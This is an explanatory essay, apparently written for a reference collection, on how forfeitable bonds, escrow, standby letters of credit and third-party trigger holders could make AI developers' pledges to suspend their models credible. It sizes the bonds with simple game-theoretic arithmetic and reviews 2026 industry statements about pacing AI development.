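# Bonds, Escrow and Third-Party Trigger Holders for Pledges to Suspend AI Systems

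## Suspension pledges and why a promise alone is weak

A suspension pledge is a promise to stop running a named AI system or class of systems, usually if a stated condition is met or if others stop too. The pledgor, the party making the promise, may be a state or a company that develops AI. Interest in this general kind of promise rose in the second half of 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies publicly said that development should slow down.

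Making such a promise costs the pledgor little, but keeping it may cost billions months or years later, when the pledgor faces different rivals and customers and perhaps has a different board. Others will rely on the promise only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that when the time comes the pledgor will be better off keeping it or will be unable to break it. Three devices are meant to make the promise credible. The pledgor can post a forfeitable bond, which is money or other assets that it loses if it breaks the pledge and otherwise gets back. It can give shutdown authority to an outsider, the holder, who then decides whether the system runs. It can also agree to a contract with terms that take effect automatically once an agreed event, the suspension trigger, has occurred.

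### What it means to stop running a model

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. A leading model usually runs in many places. Customers use it through apps and through interfaces that let other companies build it into their products, and the developer's staff use it for programming and research. Partners may also hold copies, such as a cloud company that serves the model from its own data centres or a government agency with a private installation. The developer's management can order its staff to stop serving customers and stop using the model internally, but it needs a partner's cooperation to stop copies on that partner's machines. If the developer has published the weights for download, it has no way to identify everyone who holds a copy and ask them to stop.

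Internal use is the easiest thing for a pledge to leave out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and he attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build its own successors. If a developer stopped serving customers but kept using its systems internally, that process would continue. It might even speed up, because chips that had served customers would be free for research.

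Suspension withdraws a system that people already use, whereas a pause in training stops work on the next model and leaves every current product on sale. Suspension also differs from "pacing", a term the industry adopted in 2026 for limiting how fast capabilities improve. Pacing, Amodei wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The loss from a suspension reaches outsiders at once, such as a software firm whose product calls the model hundreds of times an hour or a clinic whose staff dictate their notes to it. Suspension is also unusually easy to reverse, because the developer keeps the weights and the chips. A developer that cheats can have revenue the same day, without the wait for a saleable model that follows cheating on a training pause.

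### Why a sincere promise can fail

In a hypothetical case with round figures, two developers, A and B, each promise to stop running their most capable model for six months if an agreed finding of danger comes in. Each earns $50 billion a year, 40% of it from that model.

The model brings each developer $20 billion a year, so a six-month suspension costs each of them about $10 billion in sales. Suppose that both sign in good faith and both stop when the finding comes in. A's position has changed since it signed, because neither its customers nor B's now have service. If A alone restarts, it can compete for both companies' $10 billion in sales, up to $20 billion in total, with no rival of equal quality, and some of the customers it gains will stay after B returns. Had B never stopped, A could have hoped only to win back its own share. The gain from breach (G), which is what the pledgor earns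 by running the system when it promised not to, is therefore highest when the rival keeps its promise and customers have no equally good alternative. The $20 billion is a ceiling, since sales are not profits and many customers would make do with older models, but a bond has to be measured against sums of this kind.

B can make the same calculation and knows that A can. Either may therefore break the pledge for fear of being the only one to suspend, even if neither is greedy. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) models this situation as a game in which both players prefer joint restraint to joint cheating, but each does best by cheating while the other holds back. If the players move in turn, only one needs to be able to make a binding promise, because the other can then go first. If they must move at the same time, as two developers that have to switch off together must, both need to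 be able to make enforceable promises.

Reputation is the usual reason for a company to keep its word, but it works badly for suspension pledges. Customers want the suspended system back, so they have no reason to leave a company that breaks its pledge by restoring it. Any punishment has to come from regulators, employees or the wider public.

No sane management wants to cause a catastrophe, which is probably the best reason to expect A to stay stopped voluntarily if the danger finding is sound. But A would collect the revenue from restarting while the risk fell on everyone, and a company losing money every day has a motive to decide that the evidence was weaker than it first looked, or that its engineers have already fixed the fault. People inside the industry do not sound confident in voluntary restraint. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a joint statement by 1,386 employees of frontier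 AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, on countries as well as companies. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

### Four ways to pay for belief

A sincere pledgor and an insincere one can issue the same press release. A costly signal, the scholarly term for one that carries a cost only the sincere pledgor would accept, may distinguish them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two kinds that state leaders use. They can sink costs by spending on something like a troop mobilisation, where the money is gone whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through, typically because an angry public at home would punish them.

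*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two types to this pair, instalment costs and reducible costs. The four types cover every combination of when the cost falls, now or later, and whether it depends on the signaller's later conduct. In October 2023, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the scheme to AI. The examples below come from that brief, and the ratings come from Quek's experiments.

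| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example in AI (CSET) | Average credibility at cost 0 / 2 / 10 (Quek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building facilities to test models | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: due on breach | Public commitments to test models | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |
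| Reducible | Now | Yes: offset by keeping the commitment | Investment in more interpretable models | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |

A forfeitable bond belongs in the last row. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places in the same row assets that a state would leave in escrow, with a third party who releases them only on agreed conditions. The pledgor pays the bond when it makes the promise and gets the money back by keeping it. A fine due after a breach looks similar but is a case of tied hands, because somebody must still collect it from a company that may by then have strong reasons to resist and the legal means to do so. Sunk and instalment costs strengthen a suspension pledge less. If developer A spends $5 billion on a safety institute, observers may learn something about A's present intentions, but in the second month of the suspension A has the same reasons to restart as it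 would have had without the institute.

Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read about a Country X that threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Sending the threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of up to 10. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. In the reducible version, X has already paid and gets the sum back only if it follows through, which is effectively a bond. Raising the reducible cost from 0 to 2 made the threat more credible, as did raising it from 2 to 10, whereas with the other three kinds a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost.

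That is encouraging for bonds, though less so than it first appears. At a cost of zero, all four versions describe the same bare threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone moved ratings by more than a point. The reducible version started lowest and had the most room to rise, and at the highest cost it was rated about the same as tied hands. Participants were also judging a threat of war, which is quite different from a company's promise to switch off a product. The experiment supports only the claim that ordinary people find a recoverable stake persuasive, even a small one. Whether the stake would make A keep its promise depends on how it compares with G.

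Money on deposit is the purest case of a reducible cost, but Quek also counts steps that reduce the losses from carrying out the promised action. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantánamo. The evacuation did little to help win a war, but it reduced what the United States stood to lose in one. A developer could similarly prepare a fallback in advance, for instance by testing an older model as a substitute and writing the switch into customer contracts. A developer that has paid for such a fallback has already covered part of the expense of suspension, and its customers have less reason to press for a restart.

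### Binding oneself, hostages and collateral

The idea of gaining credibility by giving up options goes back to the 1950s, and Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits it to the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling illustrated it with a house sale. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so is useless, because the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe that he would refuse it.

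Schelling himself noted that the seller can undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Because a forfeit transfers money rather than destroying it, the people concerned can bargain the commitment away if they can all meet. He suggested spreading the bet over many people, so that gathering them all would be too hard. He also imagined institutions that would specialise in holding such claims and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

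The problem is worse for a suspension pledge than for the house sale. If A makes its promise only to B, B can release A, and will gladly do so in return for its own release. Customers of both would welcome the deal. The people the suspension protects have no say in it unless the holder of the bond represents them, and that holder must be someone A and B cannot persuade or bribe, even together.

Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody will lend money to, or otherwise rely on, a party that cannot be held to account. A developer that announces a pledge on social media has given no one a right to sue. Schelling also pointed out that people often cannot observe whether a promise has been kept, so they have to tie the bargain to something they can see. Outsiders can easily see whether a developer is serving customers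 but not whether it is using a system internally, so a pledge that covers internal use needs some visible stand-in. Where trust is thin, he recommended dividing the exchange into small parts. For example, two donors who each promise the Red Cross a million dollars, on condition that the other pays too, can contribute in small alternating sums, so that neither ever risks more than one installment. A and B could likewise suspend month by month, though each would then be free to restart as soon as it suspected the other.

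Hostages were used before bonds, as Schelling mentions in a footnote. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, brought the idea into the economics of the firm. Companies that depend on each other make irreversible investments that are specific to their relationship and lose value if it ends, so the asset at risk serves as a hostage. Two developers would be in this position if they had jointly built an expensive testing centre that would be useless to both if their pact collapsed.

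One set of published reading notes on Williamson rejects the argument outright, on the grounds that the holder will execute or return the hostage depending on what suits the holder at the time, and everyone can foresee this. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and it shows that the holder's incentives need as much design as the pledgor's. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives the example of William Marshal, whose father handed him over as a boy to King Stephen of England as surety for a truce, then broke the truce. The king had overestimated how much the father valued his son, and he was unwilling to hang the boy.

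A lender who seizes a house as collateral can sell it, but King Stephen would have gained nothing by killing the child he held hostage. *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (Kronman, 1985) considers exchange where no state enforces contracts, so the parties have to rely on security such as hostages or collateral. Two governments are in roughly that position, and so are two companies whose pledge no judge would recognise. A cash bond is collateral, so its holder has the advantage of not sharing Stephen's reluctance to act. But a holder who may keep the money also has a reason to find a breach where there was none.

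### What developers have promised

Calls for a pause began in 2023, and by the following year several developers had written conditional promises into their safety policies. A primer published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024 calls these if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place. By then, sixteen companies had announced that they intended to adopt such commitments. Three had published detailed versions, which differed in what they said about stopping. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for risk after mitigations, and would develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment or development as needed to keep to its own safety standards. Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment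 or development, or implement additional protocols", which allowed it to add protocols instead of stopping.

These policies came closer to suspension pledges than most of what followed, because they named conditions and treated stopping as a real possibility. But they were voluntary and carried no forfeit for breaking them, and Google DeepMind's policy let the company decide case by case which protections a given danger required.

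The 2026 statements were more prominent but committed their signatories to less. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. None of the signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to stop anything, though one, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

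*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's rivals endorsed his first essay within nine hours of its publication on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay is costly, but OpenAI bears that cost whether or not it ever stops a model. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard the whole thing as an attempt to capture the regulators. A pledge that ties a company's hands depends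 on an audience that will punish the company for breaking it. Sacks was in effect volunteering to be part of that audience, but one critic's scorn is a small penalty compared with several billion dollars.

Later that month the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia, with OpenAI's Greg Brockman and President Trump, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", Tom's Hardware reported in *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Two of the commitment's four points concern internal controls on models and an internal team to check that the controls work, so the checking stays within the company that could lose from it. Amodei has written about a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that favoured outside evaluators across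 the industry.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He cited the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The essay does not amend Anthropic's policy, but the promise in it depends on Anthropic changing its mind, whereas the company's 2024 promise depended on whether its protections had kept up with its models' capabilities.

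Amodei asks readers to judge Anthropic by its record, and says the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but replies that at other times it does not. Even a spotless record would leave part of the problem unsolved, because past sacrifices cannot change how much Anthropic would gain by restarting after its rivals had stopped.

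As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have posted a bond against a promise to stop a model, or to have given an outsider the authority to shut one down. The closest arrangement is access for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has begun to provide. Altman said OpenAI would provide it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei describes the evaluators' job as verifying, reporting and helping to assess, and he mentions no power to switch anything off.

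## How large a forfeitable bond must be

With no existing bonds to copy, the size has to come from comparing what a cheat stands to gain with what it stands to lose. The gain is G. The loss depends on the forfeiture probability, p, which is the chance that somebody detects the breach, proves it and actually takes the money. If that happens, the pledgor loses the bond, B, and also suffers whatever else exposure brings, such as fines, resignations and a harder time with regulators. Call these other losses R. A pledgor that looks only at average returns will not profit from a breach if

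p(B + R) ≥ G,

which means that the bond must satisfy

B ≥ G/p − R.

At the exact minimum, cheating and keeping the pledge pay the same, so a real bond would need something on top.

Developer A from the earlier example has a best model that brings in $10 billion of sales over a six-month suspension. As a first estimate, G equals those sales, ignoring the cost of serving customers and any lasting loss of market share. If p is 0.5 and R is $4 billion, the bond must be at least 10/0.5 − 4, or $16 billion. It has to exceed the gain because A has an even chance of getting away with the breach and keeping everything.

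An even chance is plausible because p is the product of several chances. If outsiders have a 90% chance of noticing a breach, an 80% chance of proving it once they notice, and a 70% chance of keeping the money if A's lawyers contest the forfeiture, p is about 0.5. The table shows how the required bond changes with p when R is fixed at $4 billion. The last column uses $20 billion, the most A could earn if its rival stayed stopped.

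| Forfeiture probability (p) | Minimum bond, G = $10 billion | Yearly cost of tying up that bond, at 8% | Minimum bond, G = $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $46 billion | $3.7 billion | $96 billion |
| 0.5 | $16 billion | $1.3 billion | $36 billion |
| 0.9 | $7.1 billion | $0.6 billion | $18.2 billion |

The probability of detection might be near 0.9 for an open restart, since every customer would notice. Secret use by A's own researchers is much harder to detect, and even 0.2 may be too high. If one bond has to cover both, secret use determines its size unless it is worth much less to A than an open restart.

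The other inputs are uncertain too. At p = 0.5, every $1 billion added to G adds $2 billion to the bond. If running the model costs 40% of its revenue, G falls to $6 billion and the bond to $8 billion. If an early return would also win customers worth another $5 billion in later years, G rises to $15 billion and the bond to $26 billion. R is probably the least certain input. Customers who want the model back will not punish A for restoring it, and if nobody else does either, the bond rises from $16 billion to $20 billion.

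Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reaches a condition of the same form for a different promise, a provider's pledge to compensate clients for faulty AI-produced work. The pledge must be at least the value at stake divided by the chance of proving the failure. Bauer also sets two upper limits: the provider must have access to that much capital, and the pledge must not exceed the largest multiple of the value at stake that the law will enforce. Limits like these can rule out any workable bond. If A can raise only $12 billion, the condition holds only when p is at least 10/(12 + 4), or 0.625, and below that A needs better detection before a bond can work. In Bauer's model, the chance of proof also depends on how much the checker and the system it checks rely on the same foundation model, since they may then share errors. That would matter if auditors searched A's logs with A's own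 AI.

### What the money costs

The assumptions that each developer has $50 billion a year in sales and that 40% of it comes from its best model are round numbers. A real contract would have to use actual or forecast sales, and if the forecast proved too low, the bond could be too small by the time the trigger came.

A fixed bond can become much too small. If A's revenue doubles between signing and the suspension trigger, G rises to $20 billion and the minimum bond more than doubles, from $16 billion to $36 billion, because R stays the same. A contract could recalculate the bond each quarter from recent sales and treat a missed top-up as a breach. Others would then learn from a missed top-up that A was wavering, while its model was still on sale and before any danger finding. Linking the bond to revenue helps less if the main gain never appears as sales. Patell and Guest warn that sums which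 look very large today might seem trivial if powerful AI brings massive economic growth, and some gains between states may be too large for any bond to outweigh.

While the bond is on deposit, A cannot spend the money on chips or staff. Suppose that capital costs A 8 percentage points more than the escrow account yields. Holding $16 billion there for a year then costs A about $1.3 billion, and holding it only for a six-month suspension would cost half that. But A has to post the bond well before the trigger, because it could refuse to do so after the danger finding. If the pledge stands for three years before anything happens, A will by then have paid about $3.8 billion to make it credible. A bank guarantee or pledged shares might tie up less cash, but each brings its own legal difficulties.

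This running cost gives the pledgor a reason to want inspectors. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the minimum bond by almost $9 billion and saves A about $0.7 billion a year, which could pay for extensive monitoring. A company that offers a large bond but resists inspection is choosing the more expensive way to be credible, and others may reasonably ask why.

### The day after the bond comes back

If the holder returns the bond on day 180, A can restart the system on day 181 without forfeiting it, even if the fault that caused the suspension is still there. A breach on day 170 that is discovered on day 200 also goes unpunished.

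Game theorists know a more general version of this as the last-period problem. Suppose A and B suspend their models for six months, one month at a time, and each complies because cheating would end the arrangement. In the last month there is no later cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to comply in the fifth month either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having each player pay deposits to a neutral intermediary during the game. The intermediary returns them at the end to everyone except the first player who deviated. The risk of losing the deposit deters cheating, as the risk of losing future cooperation would in a game with no end.

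A two-round game shows how a deposit can sustain cooperation. Each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate, 1 by cheating a cooperator, and nothing once cooperation has collapsed. A payment one round later is worth 90% of the same payment now. After the first round, each player deposits 0.4. A player that cooperates in the second round receives 0.6 plus its deposit, which equals the 1 it would get by cheating and losing the deposit. Cheating in the first round yields a total of 1. Cooperating in both rounds yields 0.6 minus the 0.4 deposit, then 1 in the second round, which is worth 0.9 now, for a total of 1.1. The deposit costs the player 0.04, because the 0.4 is returned one round later.

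Salizzoni and colleagues prove that in this type of game no scheme can work with a stake smaller than the temptation in the final round, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Neither more patient players nor a longer game lowers this minimum. The proof assumes that the intermediary sees every move, so with imperfect detection the minimum would have to rise, as it does when G is divided by p.

They find that deposits should come as late as possible, because money paid early sits idle for longer. Where early withdrawal is the main worry, as in international agreements, they recommend collecting more at the start. Late payment is hard to arrange for a suspension pledge, because nobody knows when the trigger will come. In their basic design, a player also never deposits more than it earns in the same period. A suspended model earns nothing, so A would have to build up its $16 billion stake while the model was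 still on sale, and that sum is more than nine months of the model's entire revenue.

Returning the bond in stages costs less than holding all of it to the end. Halfway through the suspension, A has only $5 billion of sales left to gain from a new breach, so the minimum bond is 5/0.5 − 4, or $6 billion. The holder could then return $10 billion without tempting A to start cheating, but the full bond must still be available if secret use in the first month is discovered in the fourth. If investigators need up to 90 days to uncover a breach, each repayment should be delayed by 90 days. The holder would keep the whole $16 billion until day 90, reduce it to $6 billion by day 180 and return the rest over roughly the next eight weeks.

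None of this helps if the danger outlasts the pledge. The contract could tie the final release to an event, such as an evaluator's finding that the developer has fixed the fault, though A would then have a financial stake in the evaluator's opinion. The contract could instead require early renewal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses chips whose owners could irrevocably bind them to a set of rules for a fixed time. It proposes that owners promise to renew some time before the old commitment runs out, so that anyone planning to leave gives the others warning. Similarly, A might have to post its next six-month bond by day 120 of the current one, which would give B two months' notice if A failed to do so.

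### When the rival has stopped too

The $16 billion bond covers only A's own lost sales. If B has also stopped, G can be as high as $20 billion, which raises the minimum bond to $36 billion. Each pledge therefore needs a larger bond when both A and B suspend than when only one does.

A reciprocity clause, which frees B to restart if A does, reduces what A gains by restarting. Suppose B notices within a month and follows. A earns up to $3.3 billion in its month alone and then its usual $1.7 billion in each of the remaining five, for a total of about $11.7 billion. The minimum bond drops from $36 billion to about $19 billion. This reduction depends on B seeing the restart, which it would not if A were using the model only internally. The clause also cannot replace the bond, because A would still regain its own sales by restarting. And it punishes A by putting a second dangerous system back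 into service, which conflicts with the purpose of a safety agreement.

Reciprocity is more attractive when the bonds are signed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes hypothetical AI agents that run companies and commit not to build systems beyond certain capability thresholds without sufficient safeguards, so long as others do the same. It also mentions assurance contracts, the principle behind the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where nobody pays unless enough others do. Under such a contract, A's bond would take effect only when B's did, so A would not risk tying up billions while B carried on as before.

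### Telling a sincere pledgor from a cheat

A developer that means to keep its pledge pays much less for a bond than a developer that does not. For a six-month suspension with a $16 billion bond, a sincere A pays about $0.6 billion in capital costs. Even a 2% chance that the holder wrongly finds a breach adds an expected loss of $320 million. An insincere A pays the same capital costs and also expects to lose 0.5 × (16 + 4), or $10 billion, which eliminates its gain from breaking the pledge. Only a sincere developer has a reason to sign, so signing is evidence that a developer intends to comply.

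A bond that is too small does not deter a cheat from signing. With a $6 billion bond, a cheat expects to lose $5 billion and gain $10 billion, or as much as $20 billion if its signature persuades B to stop. The bond then does harm, since B might have been more careful without it. Patell and Guest similarly argue that the penalty for breaking a public promise between states must exceed the gain that even a highly aggressive state would see in breaking it. Otherwise, such a state could feign restraint, wait until it had the advantage, and renege.

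A large bond may also reflect wealth rather than sincerity, since a rich company with doubtful intentions may find $16 billion more easily than a smaller one that would have kept its promise. And the people who sign may not be in charge later. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem: a signal that would be credible if intentions were fixed can fail when they change. A bond remains credible after a change of management better than most signals do, because the new board stands to lose the same money. A bond should not be read as proof of good character, but it can still give a company of poor character a reason to behave.

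### Deposits in public-goods games

Most research on refundable deposits concerns public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they paid for them. Clean air is the usual example. Reduced danger from AI is similar, since a developer that keeps running its model still benefits when its rivals stop. In *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2007) designed a deposit scheme for agreements like the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, where no common authority can punish free-riders. Each party first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all of them pay, each gets its deposit back only if it makes its agreed contribution. If even one declines, the institution refunds all deposits and the parties proceed without the scheme.

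The deposit must exceed what a party saves by not contributing, minus the benefit it would have received from its own contribution. Suppose each of the two developers would lose $10 billion of sales by stopping, and each values the safety gained at 60 cents for every dollar of sales that either gives up. If both stop, A gains $12 billion worth of safety and comes out $2 billion ahead. If only B stops, A keeps its sales and still gets $6 billion worth of safety. A therefore gains $4 billion more by cheating than by stopping, so a deposit slightly above $4 billion is enough when detection is certain and R is zero. This is less than half of the sales A would lose by stopping, because A would also lose $6 billion worth of safety by cheating.

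However large the deposit, the scheme helps only developers that already prefer stopping together to not stopping. With the same numbers as above, if the developers value the safety at 40 cents on the dollar, a joint suspension leaves each of them $2 billion worse off, and neither will pay in. The scheme therefore offers nothing to a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated or expects most of the harm to fall on other people.

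Gerber and Wichardt show that once everyone has deposited, contributing is each party's best choice whatever the others do. But the parties may not deposit in the first place. When the institution keeps a small fee, the game has exactly two stable outcomes of the kind they study, one in which everyone deposits and one in which nobody does. A developer that expects the others to stay out has no reason to pay even a small fee, so somebody has to organise the signing.

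They think the scheme's main practical merit is that the institution has little to do. It already holds the money, so it only has to resist demands to return forfeited deposits, which is easier than collecting a fine. It can also require each party to prove that it contributed. Putting the burden of proof on A in a suspension pledge would raise p considerably, because A would lose its bond unless it could show that the model had stayed off, and gaps in its records would count against it. But proving that no one used a copy of the weights anywhere is much harder than proving a cut in emissions, and an honest developer might fail to do it.

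Each party must also be able to afford the deposit and the contribution together. With a $16 billion bond and $10 billion of lost sales, A must do without $26 billion. Gerber and Wichardt suggest breaking an expensive goal into steps, with the institution checking contributions every year or month and returning the deposits so the parties can reuse the money. That suits emissions cuts better than a suspension. A bond sized for one month covers only one month's gain, so A could forfeit it and run the model for the other five months with nothing more at stake. Monthly bonds would work only if A wanted the agreement to continue for its own sake.

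Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in laboratory experiments. Participants first chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, members then chose how much to contribute, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, all deposits were refunded immediately and the group played an ordinary voluntary contribution game. When the agreement required every player to join, groups achieved nearly all of the possible gain. When it required only some of them, the deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive. A likely reason is that each player hoped to stay out and benefit from the members' contributions.

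Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. When McEvoy (2008) let coalition members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement, the total provided to the public good fell. This was partly because of substantial cheating and partly because the cost of enforcement meant that a coalition needed more members before joining was worthwhile. Provision rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join.

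The conditions in these experiments are very different from those facing a few companies the size of A and B. The small number of companies helps, because getting five signatures is easier than getting two hundred. But in the laboratory the experimenter sees every contribution, knows exactly what each player stands to gain and returns the deposits without argument. For A and B, all of these would be in dispute. The experiments are decent evidence that people understand a refundable deposit and respond to it when detection is certain. They don't provide an estimate of p for a company with secret uses for its model, and the bond ranges from $7 billion to $46 billion depending on p.

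### A model of pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the subject, though it uses a simulated population of developers who deposit no money. Developers meet in pairs and race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. Taking precautions costs something at each step. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast in the main runs but risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. Before racing, the two can agree to take precautions. A developer that breaks this agreement may be slowed down as punishment, but one that openly refuses to agree is not punished. Strategies that earn more spread through the population by imitation.

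At that speed advantage, private and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In this range, developers as a group do better with precautions, but without enforcement the unsafe strategy tends to spread. Voluntary pledges with punishment made unsafe behaviour less common there. In the lower part of the range, the most successful strategy was to sign, keep the pledge if the other side also signed, punish signatories that broke it, and skip precautions whenever the other side refused to sign. Skipping precautions in that case matters because it leaves a developer that refuses to sign with no trusting partner to exploit.

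The results were worse when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, because developers that signed and then broke their word could survive in the population. Halving the penalty also weakened the effect when an outside institution did the punishing. A prepaid bond should avoid the first problem, since a rival loses nothing when the holder keeps A's money. The second result agrees with the arithmetic of B and p, in which a weak penalty attracts signatories who intend to break the pledge.

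Han and colleagues present the freedom not to sign as an advantage because it avoids punishing risk-taking that benefits the group. This advantage is overstated because, in their model, a developer loses its own winnings in a disaster but no one outside the race is harmed. A 30% chance of disaster therefore counts as desirable innovation, which a public that would bear the harm could hardly accept. The imitation process also represents the present industry poorly. The simulated population has 100 members that copy whoever is doing best, whereas a handful of real companies would face a decision like this once or twice, with lawyers and a fair idea of what the others were planning.

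In a market this small, a single refusal changes what every other developer stands to gain or lose. Suppose a third developer, C, has an equally good model and stays out. A's customers move to C during the suspension, and some never come back. A restart would now win A less of B's business, which lowers G, but A would also permanently lose more customers with every further month off the market, which raises G. A and B would also be giving up revenue for a suspension that left a comparable system running. They could copy the successful experiments and make their bonds conditional on C's signature, but C could then block the whole agreement or demand a concession for joining.

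## Where the money sits, who receives it and how bonds fail

A bond deters developer A only if A expects to lose the money after a finding of breach (the forfeiture trigger). That depends a good deal on the instrument. Some instruments require A to hand over the money before any breach, while with others a bank or insurer pays and then tries to recover the sum from A.

| Instrument | Who pays first | Who bears the risk of default | Usual time from finding to payment |
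|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | A, in advance | The recipient, if the bank holding the cash fails | Days, unless the parties give conflicting instructions |
| Standby letter of credit | The bank | The bank, if A cannot repay it; the recipient, if the bank fails | About a week |
| Surety bond | The surety company | The surety, if A cannot repay it; the recipient, if the surety fails | Months, or longer if the surety disputes the claim |
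| Pledged shares | Nobody, until the holder sells the shares | The recipient, if the price falls | Weeks to months |
| Blockchain deposit | A, in advance | The recipient, if the tokens lose value or the code fails | Minutes |

Cash in escrow is the simplest arrangement. A transfers $16 billion to an account outside its control, and the escrow bank keeps the money in Treasury bills, since a failing bank might not repay a deposit of that size. The usual weak point is the instruction to pay, which many escrow agreements require both sides to sign. If one side demands payment and the other objects, the bank will normally keep the money until a court decides. A suspension pledge would work better if the bank could pay on a single document from the trigger holder.

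In a surety bond, a company, usually an insurer, guarantees A's promise for a fee. When the holder claims, the surety investigates and can generally raise the same defences as A, so the claim may turn into the lawsuit the bond was meant to avoid. The guarantee also depends on the surety being able to pay. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a failed surety that had backed $760,000 of bonds on four Alabama mines. By May 2017 the state had collected $127,000 of that amount.

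Pledged shares cost A almost nothing unless it breaks its promise. If it does, the holder has to find a buyer, which could take months if the shares are in a private company. Shares in A itself are poor security, because news of the breach may push down their price. If the price falls by 40%, a $16 billion pledge yields $9.6 billion. The price might rise if investors like the revenue from the restart, but the holder can't count on that. Shares in an unrelated listed company would be safer.

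A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A program stored on it can hold digital tokens and release them when it receives a particular message. Payment takes minutes, but the program cannot observe whether A has run its model, so a person or service must still send the message. The code can also be faulty. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and took tokens worth roughly $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a changed ledger that undid the theft, which showed that a payment can be reversed if enough users agree.

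### Paying on documents alone

A standby letter of credit, which is a bank's written promise to pay when someone presents certain documents, probably suits a suspension pledge best. A would ask a bank to issue one for $16 billion in favour of the holder. After a breach, the holder sends the bank a signed statement that A has broken the pledge, with any other documents the letter requires, such as a certificate from a named evaluator. The bank checks the documents against the letter. It has five banking days to do this under UCP 600, a set of international rules that many letters adopt, and at most seven business days under the US Uniform Commercial Code. If the documents match, the bank pays from its own funds and then collects from A.

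The bank decides whether to pay by comparing documents, which its staff can do quickly and cheaply. It does not investigate whether A really ran the model, because its staff cannot judge a technical dispute about server logs. If A could hold up payment by disputing the facts, the letter would be worth little more than a right to sue. So the recipient gets the money first, and A has to go to court to get it back.

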